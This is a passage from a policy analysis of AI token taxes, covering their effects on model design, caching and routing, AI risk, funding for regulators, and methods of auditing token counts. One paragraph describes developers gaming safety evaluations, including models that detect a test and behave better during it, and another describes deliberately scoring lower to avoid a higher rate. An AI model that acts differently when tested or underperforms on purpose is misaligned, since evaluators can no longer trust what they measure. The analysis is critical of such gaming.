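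Both designs would owe the same specific token tax, because they serve the same 11 trillion tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the bill also taxes training indirectly, because a company has to recover the cost of training from what it charges users to stay in business.

*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) was an early analysis of this trade-off. Developers at the time used formulas called the Chinchilla scaling laws to choose a model's size and amount of training data. These formulas minimised the cost of training but did not account for how much people would use the model afterwards. Adding the cost of inference shifted the best choice towards smaller models trained for longer. In the paper's experiments, quality kept improving up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter, although the usual formula overestimated the gains from very long training. The designs in the table have only 20 and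 160 tokens per parameter.

Later work complicates the choice but doesn't reverse it. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) argues that a developer has to forecast *T* before training begins, which is hard for a product nobody has used yet. In the table, the two designs break even at 12 trillion tokens without the tax and 10 trillion with it. The tax therefore changes the decision only for a developer whose forecast falls between those figures. A developer who expects to serve 100 trillion tokens would build the smaller model with or without the tax.

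Speed also depends on factors other than size. *Scaling Laws Meet Model Architecture* (2025) found that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters processed more tokens per second than another with 0.6 billion. By the rule of two operations per parameter, the faster model does 2.5 times as much computing per token. A FLOP tax would therefore favour the slower model, and a tax on chip-hours would favour the faster one. Both 2025 papers on inference efficiency fitted their formulas to models with fewer than 400 million parameters and tested them on models with a few billion at most, so the exact trade-off for commercial models is uncertain.

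### Reasoning length and repeated attempts

Customers can often choose how long a model reasons. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings, with medium as the default, and Artificial Analysis ran all five through its Index. The last two columns show how much each levy would add to the charge for output, which is priced at $50 per million tokens.

| Effort | Output tokens (millions) | Score | 50 cents per million | 10% |
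|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10.3 | 43 | $5.15 | $51.50 |
| Medium | 18.2 | 52 | $9.10 | $91.00 |
| High | 25.6 | 55 | $12.80 | $128.00 |
| Extra high | 32.3 | 55 | $16.15 | $161.50 |
| Maximum | 54.3 | 57 | $27.15 | $271.50 |

Going from low to medium effort gained nine points for 7.9 million more tokens, while going from extra high to maximum gained two points for 22 million more. A customer who wanted to save tax would therefore give up the longest reasoning first, with little loss of quality. But the specific levy of 50 cents adds only 1% to the price of Astra's output, which would persuade hardly anyone to change the setting. It would double the price of Luna's output. The levy therefore discourages long reasoning mainly in cheap models, which may need it most to make up for being small.

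A specific levy also encourages developers to do more computing per token. One way is to use a looped transformer, which sends each token through some of its layers several times. Thinking Machines released one, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026. Extra loops add computing but no tokens, so neither a token tax nor a compute tax that assumed two operations per parameter would count them. Reasoning that happens inside the network also leaves less text for a person to read.

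Failed attempts add tokens, so a lower levy is enough to remove a small model's price advantage. If the small model in the first example succeeds only 80% of the time, while the large one always succeeds, a customer who can tell at no cost when an answer is wrong and tries again will need 1.25 attempts on average with the small model. Those attempts use 12,500 tokens and cost 3.75 cents. Without a levy, the small model is still cheaper than the large one, but a specific levy of 24 cents per million tokens would make the two cost the same, compared with $1.25 when the small model never failed.

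Agents add tokens in a similar way, since they usually reread their history at each step. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 turns on one set of office tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 60. If each turn added 5,000 tokens to the history, as in the earlier simulation, a model would read 1.5 million tokens over 24 turns and 9.15 million over 60. The specific levy would be 75 cents on the shorter job and $4.58 on the longer one.

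Most of those tokens would be cached input. At Fable 5.2's cached rate, 9.15 million tokens cost $1.83, so a 10% levy would add 18 cents. Some of the extra turns may also improve results, since GPT-5.6 Sol, which took 45 turns, scored higher on these tasks than Astra.

### Caching and routing

A compute tax rewards caching, because cached input needs little new computing. A 10% levy on the customer's bill does too, because it increases the saving from caching by 10%. A fixed levy per token adds no incentive if it treats cached and fresh tokens alike, because the customer owes the same tax either way. Exempting cached tokens would fix this, but they are not entirely free to provide. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains that they occupy memory whether or not anyone uses them again, which is why OpenAI and Anthropic charge a premium to store them.

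Taxing cached tokens at the full rate could lead companies to waste computing. Suppose an agent on Fable 5.2 has a history of 200,000 tokens, which costs 4 cents to reread from the cache at each step. The agent could replace it with a summary of 20,000 tokens. Reading the history once more, writing the summary and processing it as fresh input would cost about $1, and each later step would cost 0.4 cents. Without a levy, summarising pays off only if the job has at least 28 more steps, but a levy of 50 cents per million tokens would cut that to 9.

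For a job with 15 steps left, the company would keep the full history without the levy and spend 60 cents on computing. With the levy, it would summarise the history and spend about $1.06 on computing to avoid a larger tax bill. The job would use far fewer tokens and look more efficient, but it would use 46 cents more of the provider's services. A 10% levy would not change the point at which the company switches to summarising, which would stay at 28 steps.

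Routing means sending each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (Meta AI Research, 2026) lists routing, tool calls and coding subtasks among the intended uses of Meta's Muse Ember. A common method is to try a small model first and pass the task to a large one if the small one fails. If an attempt costs *s* on the small model and *L* on the large one, trying the small model first saves money when its success rate is above *s*/*L*.

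In the two-model example, that threshold is 75% both without a levy and with a 10% levy. The compute tax in the first table lowers it to 71%, so more tasks would go to the small model first, while a specific levy of 50 cents raises it to 85%, so fewer tasks would. For GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the threshold is only 22% without a levy and 28% with the 50-cent levy, so most companies with access to both would try Sol first in either case. These thresholds don't show whether moving work between large and small models makes AI use safer.

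### Would the tax make companies more efficient?

Digital Today reports that Cuban expects a token tax to push companies to improve tokenisation, caching, routing and the choice of where to do their computing, which would reduce the strain on the American power grid. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril, replied that companies already have enough economic incentive to be efficient.

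Plenty of evidence supports Luckey's view. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and its *A scorecard for the AI age* sets "more successful work per dollar" as the goal for an earlier family of models. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week and cost 31% less per task. Guides for customers also recommend economizing. Popular AI's *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) suggests keeping the cheaper model as the default and saving Astra for difficult work, and Oz's *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* recommends caching and delegating to subagents. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, a summary of a conference talk, the cost of a given level of intelligence falls by a factor of 10 to 100 within six to eighteen months.

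Still, a levy could push companies to save more tokens than they already do. Using a million fewer output tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra saves a company $40 without a levy and $40.50 with Cuban's, an increase of about 1%. Using a million fewer cached tokens on Luna saves 1 cent without the levy and 51 cents with it. The incentive to save tokens therefore gets the largest proportional increase where tokens are cheapest, which is usually where they use the fewest resources.

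A specific token tax clearly encourages only one of Cuban's four improvements, better tokenisation. It encourages caching only if cached tokens get a lower rate, and it tends to discourage routing to small models when they use more tokens. It gives companies no reason to move computing to regions with spare power, because the tax is the same wherever the chips are. Cuban's exemptions for open-source and local models would also let some customers pay less tax by switching to those models without becoming more efficient.

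Luckey's reply is incomplete too, because companies economise on the costs they pay, and a data centre may impose costs on the grid that its electricity bill does not include. If so, companies would use too much power even if they competed hard to cut their own costs. A tax could correct that, but an electricity charge, set higher where the grid is short of capacity, would do so more directly than a levy that charges the same for a Luna token as for an Astra token.

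## Whether charging for use reduces the risks of AI

A usage levy could make AI safer if people used AI less, if companies switched to safer models and practices, or if the government spent the proceeds on oversight. The records it produces could also help a safety regulator. Each of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a levy too small to change anyone's behaviour could still pay for a large testing agency. A sharp fall in AI use might not reduce the most dangerous uses.

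### Less use

Under the stronger customer response assumed in the revenue estimates above, a 10% levy cuts use by 10% and a 3% levy cuts it by 3%. At the growth rate in Bain's figures, use would recover from the 10% cut in about 23 days and from the 3% cut in less than a week. Levies of this size would therefore give safety researchers days or weeks of extra time.

A levy removes the uses that were barely worth their price, and these are not necessarily the harmful ones. If a fraudster spends $50 on tokens to steal $10,000, a 10% levy adds only $5 to the cost and will not stop the fraud.

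A levy can more easily deter harm that people mass-produce for a small profit. Suppose a spammer uses GPT-6 Luna, which charges 50 cents per million output tokens, to generate a million messages of 200 tokens each. The output costs $100, and a levy at Cuban's ceiling of 50 cents per million tokens adds another $100. A spammer who expected $150 in revenue would give up, but honest users of cheap models would also give up if their work was worth as little.

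Faivre and Cen argue that a corrective tax charged close to the customer suits harms that grow with use, provided that buyers respond to the price and have less harmful alternatives. If the harm arises in production and can't be undone, they argue that the tax should apply further upstream. They contrast the harm from AI's electricity consumption, which grows with use, with the unrestricted release of a frontier model without safeguards, which can't be reversed. Corrective taxes also work badly when the state can't vary the rate with the factors that determine the expected harm. The next table applies these conditions to some of the harms they list.

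| Harm | Grows with total use? | Main obstacle to a usage levy |
|---|---|---|
| Strain on electricity and water supplies | Yes | The harm per unit differs from place to place |
| Misinformation | Roughly | Nobody can trace most damage to particular outputs |
| Discrimination and loss of privacy | Partly | A price implies that a paid-for violation is acceptable |
| Cyberattacks | Weakly | The harm depends on who is asking, and for what |
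| Catastrophic misuse or loss of control | Hardly | One event may be irreversible, and its probability is speculative |

### Energy and a biological weapon

Energy is the easier case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each kilowatt-hour costs outsiders 2 cents in pollution and strain on the grid, and that a large model uses 10 kilowatt-hours per million tokens and a small one uses 1. The right tax per million tokens is then 20 cents for the large model and 2 cents for the small one. A uniform levy of 11 cents would be about half the right amount for the large model and more than five times the right amount for the small one. An electricity charge with local rates would be far more accurate, though Faivre and Cen warn against charging twice for harm that an environmental tax already covers.

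Suppose someone needs 5,000 output tokens of advice from a frontier model to finish a biological weapon. At $40 per million, the tokens cost 20 cents. A 10% levy would add 2 cents, and one at Cuban's ceiling would add a quarter of a cent. The levy would have to be $200,000 per million tokens to add even $1,000. At that rate, the firm in the first section, which uses 660 million tokens a month, would owe $132 million a month.

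A government could instead charge every request for the average risk. If one request in a trillion led to $100 billion of damage, the expected damage would be 10 cents per request. Like an insurance premium, a 10-cent tax would raise enough, on average, to pay for the damage. But it would stop many harmless requests worth less than 10 cents to the people making them, and the attacker would still pay it. Compensation is also worth little if the damage includes many deaths.

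A levy fails to prevent misuse because it charges for volume, while the danger depends on what a person requests and why. The provider can sometimes see both, and can refuse the request or close the account. A small change in price does not affect these decisions about access.

### When a limit does better than a price

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared taxing an activity with limiting its quantity when the government does not know exactly how much people value it. Suppose each unit of AI use is worth $1 less to buyers than the one before. The government sets either a tax or a limit that would produce the right amount of use if its forecast of demand were correct. But every unit turns out to be worth $10 more to buyers than the government expected.

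| | Harm per unit is constant | Harm rises by $4 with each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 10 more units | 2 more units |
| What happens under the tax | 10 more units | 10 more units |
| What happens under the limit | No change | No change |
| Loss from the tax | $0 | $160 |
| Loss from the limit | $50 | $10 |

With constant harm, the tax lets buyers go ahead whenever the use is worth more than the damage, which is what the government wants. With steeply rising harm, the tax allows eight units too many, and those units do a great deal of damage. In general, if the value of a unit falls by *b* with each extra unit, the harm rises by *h*, and *σ*² is the average squared error in the forecast of what a unit is worth, then

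advantage of the tax over the limit = *σ*²(*b* − *h*) / 2*b*².

A tax does better than a limit when *h* is smaller than *b*, and a limit does better when *h* is larger. For energy, the harm from one more kilowatt-hour is nearly constant most of the time, which favours a tax. On a hot evening when the grid is close to capacity, one more data centre could cause a blackout, so a limit on consumption in those hours is safer.

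By Weitzman's comparison, uncertainty about how dangerous AI is does not alone give a government reason to prefer limits to taxes. A government that underestimates the harm of each unit will set a tax too low or a limit too high, and either one allows the same excess use. But demand for AI and its danger may be linked, since a jump in a model's abilities can raise both. Under a tax, use would then grow just as it became more harmful, which favours limits.

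One kind of limit is a fixed number of permits that companies can trade. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) treats such measures mainly as incentives for efficiency. It compares them with taxes on electricity, emissions or FLOPs, and with a token tax, which it calls promising because the tax penalises wasteful use. Permits for total computing could hold down energy use, but they would not help prevent the biological weapon, because 5,000 tokens fit under any national limit.

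To prevent catastrophic misuse, a government would want to keep the number of unvetted people who can use a dangerous capability close to zero. A licence can limit that number directly, by requiring a developer to show that its safeguards work before release or by restricting some functions to approved laboratories. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) considers a licence as an alternative to a tax, but notes the risk of regulatory capture, since start-ups would have to meet the same requirements as massive corporations.

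The US Congress can pass a tax more easily than most other laws. Faivre and Cen point out that major tax legislation can pass by a simple majority, through a process called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need enough votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Congress might therefore adopt a tax where a licence would work better.

### Rates that depend on risk

A levy with one rate for every model gives developers no reason to make their models safer. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* suggests a tax of *T* = *R* × *M*, where *R* is an AI system's revenue and *M* is its misalignment, or how far it departs from what humanity wants. The tax would range from nothing for a perfectly aligned system (*M* = 0) to all revenue for a completely misaligned one (*M* = 1). At Anthropic's annual revenue run rate of $81 billion, reducing *M* from 0.10 to 0.08 would save the company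 $1.6 billion a year.

There is no agreed way to measure *M*, however. Revenue is also a doubtful measure of a system's impact, because a free model can do as much damage as an expensive one.

A discount for models that pass independent evaluations would be more practical, and Faivre and Cen discuss exemptions tied to benchmarks for safety, fairness or privacy. If a 3% levy fell to 1.5% for models that pass, a company with $81 billion of sales would save $1.2 billion a year. The obvious body to set the tests in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI in the 2026 fiscal year, less than a hundredth of what that company would save.

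With that much money at stake, companies would try hard to game the tests. A developer could train its model on similar questions, submit a more cautious version than the one it sells, or block dangerous requests only in the wordings that evaluators tend to use. Some models can also detect a test and behave better during it. Faivre and Cen warn that companies may satisfy the formal test while changing little about the underlying risk. Secret questions, unannounced tests of the version on sale and repayment of the discount after a later failure would all make gaming harder, but an evaluator with a budget of $10 million could not do much of this.

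A discount makes most sense for qualities that improve by degrees, such as how often an agent exceeds its instructions. Evaluators who rewarded refusals of harmful requests would also have to measure usefulness, because otherwise a developer could score well with a model that refused almost everything. A discount is the wrong tool for dangerous capabilities, because if a model failed the test by giving working instructions for a biological weapon, its developer would pay the full 3% and could keep selling it.

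Legislators could also charge higher rates for more capable models, which would push some work towards smaller ones, but they would need a way to measure capability. Faivre and Cen consider thresholds based on training compute or the number of parameters brittle, because companies can restructure around them. Thresholds based on test scores would give companies a reason to make their models do slightly worse on the test. If the rate rose from 3% to 6% at a score of 60, a company with $10 billion of sales would pay $300 million at a score of 59 and $600 million at 60. A gradual scale would reduce this incentive but not remove it.

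Higher rates for capable models would also apply to people defending software against attacks. Software owners can use the same models as attackers to find flaws, but they may need many more tokens because they have to check all the code, while an attacker needs only one flaw.

### The research that nobody buys

Developers increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, and a levy at the point of sale does not cover this work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, puts the AI use of the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices. The figure was just over $600 in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reach $23,000 a day.

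If OpenAI bought this service from another company, a 10% levy would add $240 a day to the cost of the median researcher's use, or $60,000 over 250 working days. But OpenAI runs its own models, so a tax on sales would add nothing to that cost.

This use is growing much faster than the market as a whole. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also values usage at list prices. OpenAI found that the median active user in its research department generated 56 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

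A developer may spend only a minority of its computing budget on serving paying customers. The economist Gan (2026) calculates in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, using one leading developer's 2026 accounts, that at least 73% of the company's spending on computing went to other uses. This share includes training as well as research agents, so it does not measure internal inference alone.

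A sales levy could even increase internal use. Suppose a developer earns $1.05 by selling an hour on a chip to customers and values the same hour at $1.00 for research. Without a levy, it sells the hour. If it has to absorb a 10% levy, it keeps about 95 cents from the sale, and research becomes the better use. Such a switch is quite possible, since Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" in a filing that Gan quotes. Faivre and Cen raise a similar concern that companies that buy AI might develop their own models to avoid a tax on API use.

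Whether the switch is dangerous depends on what the research is for. Gan models a developer that starts with 50% of its computing in research to make models more capable, 5% in safety research and 45% in serving customers. Moving about 10 percentage points of computing from customers to safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. These percentages come from an assumed scenario, not a forecast, but the direction of the effect is plausible. A levy on customers frees computing but does not control how the developer uses it. If the developer uses it to make models more capable, those models arrive sooner, and safety researchers have less time to prepare for them.

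A tax on chip-hours, or the minimum taxable amount in Wyden's data centre proposal, would close the gap in coverage but probably would not slow the research. Even if a 2% charge cut internal use by 2%, use that doubles every month would recover in less than a day. A government that wanted to restrain this work would need limits, such as those that Gan attributes to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: minimum shares of computing for customers and for transparent safety research, restrictions on which models developers may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk.

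### Would a levy spread power or create dependence?

Lucas Irwin, the token tax proposal's lead author, also defends it as a way to counter concentration of power. According to INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, the announcement of a talk he gave in October 2026, AI threatens to erode government revenue and leave economic and geopolitical power in very few hands. A token tax would let governments capture some of the value. Irwin and colleagues expect it to raise money for countries with no leading AI companies, because it applies where the customer is.

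The tax would move money from AI companies to governments, but it is less clear that it would also shift power. A 3% levy would leave the companies with 97% of their sales revenue, as well as control of the models, chips and research. A dominant company would also keep its position in the market. Any effect on power would depend on much higher rates or on how governments used the money. Irwin's project includes a planned simulation of a token tax's effects on the British economy, which may provide better evidence.

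Irwin and colleagues also warn that AI could make governments less responsive to their citizens. Governments respond to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes, and that dependence would weaken if AI produced most of the wealth and tax revenue. Irwin and colleagues compare this with oil-funded states, such as Venezuela and Saudi Arabia, and conclude that countries should pass a token tax early, while governments still have a reason to look after their people. Elsewhere in the paper, they suggest collecting the tax only once AI produces transformative growth. The two positions are compatible if legislators pass the law now and let it take effect later.

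But the levy could create the dependence they fear. Suppose a government considers a safety measure that would halve AI use for six months. If the levy raised $3.9 billion a year, the government would lose about $1 billion, which is trivial in a federal budget of trillions. If a 10% levy raised $279 billion a year, as in the highest projection above, the same measure would cost $70 billion. Officials would have to find or borrow that money, and everyone whose programme relied on the levy would have a reason to oppose the measure.

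Other taxed industries suggest that this outcome is not inevitable. Governments have banned smoking in offices and restaurants despite losing tobacco tax revenue, though the tax never funded a large share of public spending. Norway earns a great deal from oil, and its government is still accountable to voters. It saves most of the proceeds in a fund and limits how much the government can withdraw each year. A country could do the same with AI revenue, so that its schools did not depend on each year's token sales. H.R. 10044 would instead spend the money immediately on full-time jobs with benefits, which would be difficult to cut when receipts fell.

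Even without a usage levy, almost any tax will depend indirectly on AI if AI comes to produce most of the economy's output. But a broad consumption tax gives the treasury less of a stake in how many tokens people use, because it collects the same amount from a dollar spent on a haircut as from a dollar spent on tokens.

### Paying for regulators

Oversight costs little compared with the revenue from even a small levy. Anthropic and OpenAI take in $131 billion a year at their current run rates, and a levy of less than 0.08% on that would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's maximum funding for 2026. A 3% levy would raise 390 times that maximum. The need for oversight money therefore supports some charge on AI companies, but not one as high as 3%. H.R. 10044 would not fund oversight, because its trust fund pays for jobs and training.

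Faivre and Cen favour a dedicated source of money because annual budgets shift with political priorities. NIST received at least $55 million for its AI work for 2026, including CAISI's share, and has asked for $73 million for 2027, but Congress could refuse. Fees on tobacco companies help to fund the Food and Drug Administration's regulation of tobacco, which Faivre and Cen cite as a precedent.

The tobacco fees also show how to fund a regulator without making its income depend on the activity it oversees. Congress fixed their total at $712 million a year, and companies share it largely according to their sales. If people smoke less, the agency's income stays the same. If a $100 million AI fee were divided the same way, Anthropic would pay about $62 million and OpenAI about $38 million, and a rule that halved AI use would not reduce the regulator's income. The fee would be meant to fund the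 regulator and would hardly discourage AI use.

Earmarking has weaknesses even when the total is fixed. Congress can cut a regulator's ordinary budget by as much as the fee brings in. Companies can also bargain over the terms when a fee comes up for renewal. Drug makers do this every five years, when they negotiate their fees and their regulator's targets for reviewing new medicines. An AI company might accept a higher fee in return for faster approval of its models.

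The proceeds could also pay for safety research. In Gan's model, early safety research is worth more because it protects against everything that comes later. The probability of catastrophe is 58% when a developer devotes a constant share to safety, but 51% when it does more of its safety work early at the same cost to customers. A levy at a constant rate brings in most of its money late, after AI use has grown, so a government that accepted Gan's reasoning would borrow against future receipts to fund safety research now.

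## How reported usage could be checked

An AI company can profit by overstating its token counts to customers who pay by the token and understating them to a government that taxes by the token. If a model generates 100 million tokens for a customer, a dishonest company could bill the customer for 110 million and report 90 million to the tax office. Irwin and colleagues design their audit to guard against a company that overcharges its users and misreports its usage to the authorities.

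For a tax of 10% of the bill, auditors mainly have to check receipts, as they do for any sales tax. But they need token counts for a fixed tax per token, for the half of H.R. 10044 that taxes the market value of tokens, and for any AI that has no price of its own.

### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues would make compute providers responsible for checking usage, in three stages:

1. The compute provider logs the tokens that a model company uses, and the tax office compares the log with the company's return.
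2. If that does not settle the count, the company pays a norm rate, a standard charge based on average usage for its type of model.
3. If the norm rate fails too, the company must show outside auditors how its model generated the output. This is called a white-box audit.

The white-box audit is a last resort because companies regard the inner workings of their models as trade secrets, which would make the audit hard to write into law. But Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody has yet solved the first two stages, so a government that adopted the design today would have to start with the white-box audit.

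### What the compute provider can see

The usage logs that cloud companies already keep do not give a token count. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The model produced 117 tokens per second when handling one request at a time and 971 when handling 64 at once. An hour of use on the same setup could therefore produce about 420,000 tokens or 3.5 million.

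A log of chip-hours gives the tax office the maximum number of tokens a company could have produced. It would expose a company that reported more than that maximum, but not one that under-reported to pay less tax.

To count tokens directly, the compute provider would need access to the model company's software or to the text passing through it. Customers would object to the provider reading their text. If the model company's software supplied the count, the provider's log would only contain the company's own figure. Irwin and colleagues want providers to collect token-level data while preserving privacy, but leave the method to future research.

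The comparison is weaker still when the compute provider and the model company are one firm, as with Google, which runs its Gemini models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to the combined firm, but the log and the return would then come from the same company, so agreement between them would prove little. Auditors could compare the log with electricity bills and chip purchases, which limit how many chip-hours the firm could have used but do not show how many tokens it processed.

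Separate firms are not always independent either. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell large amounts of computing to Anthropic, and all three have invested in it. A cloud company that reported such a customer for tax evasion would risk its own revenue. The position is better where Amazon resells Claude to its own customers, because Amazon needs a count of their usage to bill them.

### Norm rates, from oil to tokens

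The norm rate comes from Norwegian oil taxation. An oil company can shrink its taxable profit in Norway by selling crude cheaply to its own affiliate abroad. Under a 1975 law, Norway therefore taxes the company as if it had sold the oil at a norm price. An official board sets this price at what unrelated buyers and sellers would have agreed on.

Norway replaced the oil price, which companies could manipulate, and continued to measure the barrels. Irwin and colleagues would instead replace the quantity, the number of tokens, which is harder. A board can observe what unrelated companies pay for oil, but it has no outside market from which to learn how many tokens a model used to produce an answer. H.R. 10044's use of the market value of tokens is closer to Norway's approach.

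In Irwin and colleagues' version, an independent commission would keep a database of each model's average usage. A company that reported usage below a certain threshold would be taxed as if its usage matched the norm. Suppose the norm is 5,000 tokens per request and the threshold is 4,000 (both invented figures). A company that actually averages 8,000 could report 4,000 and halve its tax. An honest company whose customers ask simple questions that need only 2,000 tokens would pay for 5,000.

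The averages would be hard to set because usage varies widely even within one model. GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many output tokens at its highest effort setting as at its lowest. A fixed average would also remove the reward for using fewer tokens, at least until the commission updated it.

#### Predicting the hidden tokens

Reasoning tokens are the hardest to check because the customer never sees them. In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how many were used for each answer. They trained small language models on examples that included the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 or of a smaller model derived from it. The trained model then read a new question and its answer and predicted how many reasoning tokens had come in between. The table shows the results for one auditing model with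 1.5 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Predictions within 33% of the true count | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Mathematics | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |
| Medical | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |

The total matters most to a tax office, and many of the individual errors cancelled out there. But if a company owed $100 million for coding work, an error of 7.8% would leave $7.8 million in doubt, and the company could probably understate its usage by about that percentage without attracting attention. The size of the error also depends on the auditing model. With the smallest one tested, the total for medical questions was off by 56%.

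A much cruder predictor, which used only the lengths of the question and the answer, estimated the totals better. Its error on the totals was between 1% and 2.3% in all four categories, although it was usually far off on individual answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the predictor having memorised the overall distribution of the data.

That is a fair description of what a norm rate does, and the result is the best evidence here that one could work. But the result holds only while new requests resemble the old ones. If a company released a model that reasoned longer, or its customers moved from general questions to coding, the norm would be wrong until someone collected new data. The data would also have to come from the seller, who could try to supply examples with unusually short reasoning.

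#### Which model answered?

To apply a norm rate for each model, officials must also know which model a company ran. Cai and colleagues tested ways to find out from the outside. Their main concern was a seller who charges for one model and runs a cheaper one, such as a compressed version that stores the same model's parameters less precisely. They trained classifiers to tell the two versions apart, using 10,000 outputs from each. The classifiers were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance.

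The same method is much better at detecting larger differences between models. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which it distinguished unrelated models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. This may be enough for a norm rate, since a compressed model probably uses about as many tokens as the original. But a statistical comparison of outputs lost most of its power when the seller substituted another model for only part of the traffic.

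Log probabilities, which show the probability a model assigned to each token, are a stronger signal. An auditor can use them only if the seller provides them and the auditor has a reference copy of the model. Anthropic did not offer them in March 2025, when Cai and colleagues compared sellers. Even for the same model, log probabilities vary slightly between chips and software versions.

Under a percentage tax at a single rate, the tax office does not need to know which model earned the money, but it does if the rate depends on how risky or capable the model is.

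### Checking the count from the inside

An auditor with access to the model can test token counts much more accurately. Checking is difficult because the same text can have several valid token counts. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Damascus", which a model might generate as two tokens and a seller might report as four, while the customer sees the same word either way.

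Requiring sellers to publish the probability of each token reduces this kind of overcharging but does not end it. In experiments on one small Llama model, a seller could still overcharge by 0.3% to 11%, depending on the model's settings, while reporting only plausible counts. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that the incentive disappears only if the price depends on the characters in the text, not on how the seller divides them into tokens. A tax per character would likewise remove any gain from misreporting that division to the tax office. Neither pricing nor taxing by character would make hidden reasoning checkable, because nobody outside the company can count its characters.

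A later paper turns this into an audit. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, have an auditor send questions to the seller and record the token count that the seller reports for each answer. The auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens the model would normally need for exactly that text. The difference between the reported count and this estimate is *E*. Starting from a score of 1, the auditor calculates

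new score = old score × (1 + *λ* × *E*),

where *λ* is a small weight, 0.07 for the Llama model. If the seller is honest, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. The auditor flags the seller if the score passes 20, and the chance that an honest seller ever reaches that level is at most 5%.

If every answer were overcounted by one token, the score would grow by 7% with each answer and pass 20 after 45 answers. If the overcount were three tokens, 16 answers would be enough. Real answers vary more, but in the experiments the audit caught dishonest sellers within about 70 answers. It never flagged an honest seller in 150 trials for each of three models.

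All the sellers were simulated, and the models were small. The audit can also use counts that customers saved earlier, so a seller can't escape it by reporting honestly once the auditor arrives. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which puts it in the third stage of the Irwin design. The European Union's AI Act provides some precedent for such access, since it lets authorities demand the source code of high-risk AI systems when other checks have proved insufficient.

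#### A sealed record of the reasoning

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check hidden reasoning without revealing most of it. The seller uses software chosen by the auditor to convert each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint. It then combines all the fingerprints into a single code, which it gives to the auditor. Changing any fingerprint would change the code, so the seller can't alter the record afterwards. The auditor requests a random sample of the fingerprints and checks that they match the code.

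A seller could still pad the reasoning with worthless text to increase the bill, so two small classifiers check whether the sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether the passage is relevant to the answer. The system detected padding up to 94.7% of the time when it was three times as long as the real reasoning, and 40.1% of the time when a tenth of the tokens were false.

Honest sellers would also fail some of these checks. One classifier wrongly rejected about 12% of genuine samples and the other about 17%, partly because real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. The complete system combines several checks before it decides, but a seller who fails must reveal the original reasoning. The system also depends on sellers agreeing to take part.

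*Token Inflation* (2026) found that dishonest sellers could defeat several audits of this type, because the sellers themselves control the evidence.

#### Tokens missing from the return

These audits are mainly designed to protect customers, so they test whether the tokens on a bill are real. A tax office also needs to know whether any are missing. Artola Velasco's formula could be reversed to look for answers with counts that are too low, although the experiments did not test this. But a company could evade tax more simply by correctly reporting answers totalling 90 million tokens and leaving answers totalling another 10 million off its return. Every answer it declared would then pass the audit.

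There is also little evidence about how often sellers misstate token counts. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) examined 20 companies that resell access to models. At one of them, the usage report included extra input tokens that increased the bill, but the study could not establish where they came from.

### Hardware that signs a record

Some recent chips support attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software they are running. When a secure system starts, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain that the hardware also encrypts data in memory and on the links between chips, so that the owner of the data centre can't read or alter it.

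Attestation could cover token counts only if the approved software included a counter. The system could then sign a record of which model ran and how many tokens it processed, and the tax office could trust that record without seeing the customer's text or the model's parameters. This would solve the privacy problem in the first stage of the audit and the identity problem in the second.

The main drawback in use is lost speed. Cai and colleagues measured a 3% loss of throughput on an H100 chip that handled 64 requests at once, and a 15% loss with a single request. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found losses of 4% to 8% on the same type of chip, which shrank as the workload grew. Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's newer B200 chips and measured losses of 1% to 3% with well-configured software and 30% to 40% with standard software.

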